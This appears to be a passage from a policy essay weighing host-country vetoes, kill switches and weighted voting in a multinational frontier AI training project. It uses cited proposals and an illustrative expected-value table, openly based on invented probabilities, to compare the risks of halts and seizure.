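Some people would defend a veto that a host can use for any reason. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments might welcome such a veto instead of trying to remove it, because AI development could then proceed only with the consent of all major stakeholders. They think requiring this consent could be justified, since the consequences would be global and might threaten humanity's existence. A sponsor that puts other countries' people at risk of death arguably needs their permission, just as a surgeon needs the patient's permission even for an operation that is likely to succeed.

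Aarne and Petrie add that the power to block could help some members win better safety or a fairer division of the benefits. Without that power, a small state can ask for stricter tests, but the sponsor loses nothing by ignoring the request.

However, consent is a poor reason to give the veto to hosts in particular. Norland has a switch because it has cheap electricity, while a much larger country without a data centre has none, although its people face the same danger. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one vote as a bloc. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) go further and propose giving binding vetoes over military uses of AI research to the communities those uses would harm. They would allow vetoes only for reasons specified in advance and with a right of appeal, and they admit that hostile groups could capture the process.

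A right to refuse for any reason also makes extortion harder to condemn. If the consent belongs to Norland, Norland can argue that it may ask for something in return, as a landowner can. The members could answer that the right belongs to Norland's people and that ministers may not trade it away. But they would then be limiting the acceptable reasons for refusing, and the veto would again be close to one that can be used only for safety.

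Protection against seizure is a narrower but better reason for placing switches in several countries. The founders' kill switches in Forethought's note serve this purpose, because the United States could ignore a vote once it had taken over the data centres. MacAskill also expects a coalition of democracies to be less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because its members would demand checks on one another. Most democratic leaders also do not want to be dictators, so a group is safer than a single leader who might be the exception.

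This argument doesn't require every host to be able to stop training at will. MacAskill's shared key would help guard the weights without letting any single host halt the run. A stop-all switch could also provoke a seizure. If the United States feared that Norland would stop the run in its last week, it might disconnect Norland's switch first and call this self-defence.

### Paralysis and the case for weighted votes

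Sastry and colleagues recognise that requiring several signatures makes it harder for one reckless party to act alone, but they warn that it could give "enormous power" to everyone who can refuse. They cite work on vetocracy, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's word for a system in which so many groups can block decisions that little gets done. Such vetoes can defeat their own purpose. An environmental law that lets residents challenge new construction, for example, can also delay wind and solar farms. In a shared project, a host could likewise block a run meant to test a better safety method.

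The risk of an unjustified halt grows quickly with the number of vetoes, even if every government is usually reasonable. Suppose nine governments must each renew permission three times during a run, and each has a 1.5% chance of refusing without good reason at each renewal. If these decisions are independent, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.985²⁷, or about 66%. About a third of safe runs would therefore stop at least once.

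The usual reply is that a mistaken halt can be reversed, while a disaster may be permanent. This is persuasive if the project is well ahead, but if a rival is close behind, the members may never recover the lead they lose during a halt.

Even governments that want to escape American control may not want vetoes. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of mid-sized economies, partly because a country that relies on American or Chinese AI could have its access cut off. But they also want the partnership to decide quickly, so they recommend that member states oversee it and leave daily operations to appointed leaders. They say that long searches for consensus slowed some earlier international projects.

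Weighted voting lets a project with one dominant member decide quickly. Under MacAskill's rules, the United States could make most decisions with its 52% of the votes. MacAskill proposes this mainly for feasibility, since the United States could otherwise build AGI alone and leave its allies with no say. Forethought's study of Intelsat suggests that allies may accept an American majority with some limits. The smaller members would give up their vetoes in exchange for a place in the project and some influence over its largest decisions.

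The eight founders other than the United States would have less protection under the draft treaty in MacAskill's note than under the summary in the same note. The summary requires major decisions to have two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so at least five of the eight would have to join the United States. The draft treaty mentions only the two thirds of the votes, so the United States could pass major decisions without any of the eight if countries that joined later supplied another 15 percentage points of the vote.

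The project would sell 23% of its shares to later investors, including companies, and shares held by companies carry no votes. If companies bought the full 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States' 52% stake would become 67.5% of the vote (52/77), and it could make every major decision alone. The members could prevent this by restoring the requirement for the founders' agreement.

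### What they disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about how likely a run is to be dangerous. Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. The 10% chance of catastrophe in their model of an AI race also includes great-power war. Both estimates cover AI development as a whole, so the chance for any one run should be much lower, unless that run is expected to produce AGI.

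They also disagree about how likely the American government is to seize the model. Someone who trusts it to keep its promises gains little from the kill switches, but someone who expects a seizure will value them highly, even if they sometimes stop a safe run.

People who expect AI to cure diseases soon see delay as harmful, while people who think safety research needs more time see it as a benefit. MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, even though this would bring AGI sooner. The larger runs should give the project a lead that it can use for pauses.

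Rivals outside the project could undo that plan. If a competitor trains a similar model while the shared run is stopped, the members lose their lead and the halt may not prevent the disaster either. MacAskill would try to avoid this by barring AI trade with countries that train frontier models without permission. The partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose would start behind both the United States and China, so its members could tolerate fewer halts.

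The next table uses rough, invented probabilities to show how much the case for keeping the veto depends on how dangerous the runs are and how close a rival is. In the table, a disaster causes $1 trillion of damage. A single-state veto prevents half of all disasters when no rival is close, but only a tenth when one is close behind, because the rival would usually build the same dangerous model. In both cases a third of runs are needlessly halted for ten weeks, and each halt costs $20 billion with a close rival and $4.6 billion without one.

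| Chance that the run is dangerous | No rival close | Rival close behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Remove the veto (−$1.0 billion) | Remove the veto (−$6.6 billion) |
| 5% | Keep the veto (+$23.5 billion) | Remove or limit the veto (−$1.7 billion) |

*Average net benefit of the veto for each run.*

In the bottom right cell, the veto prevents $5 billion of damage on average (0.05 × 0.1 × $1 trillion), while needless halts cost $6.7 billion. If other members ended each needless halt after two weeks but extended the justified ones, that cost would fall to $1.3 billion, and the veto would be worth $3.7 billion a run. In the top right cell, the veto would still lose $1.2 billion even with this time limit.

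The table leaves out the risk of seizure. If a seizure would cost the other members $500 billion and the veto would prevent half of attempts, each percentage point of risk adds $2.5 billion to the veto's value. A 1% risk would then justify even an unlimited veto in the bottom right cell. The American government would probably not count its own loss of control over the model as a benefit, so it could accept every other figure and still want the veto removed.
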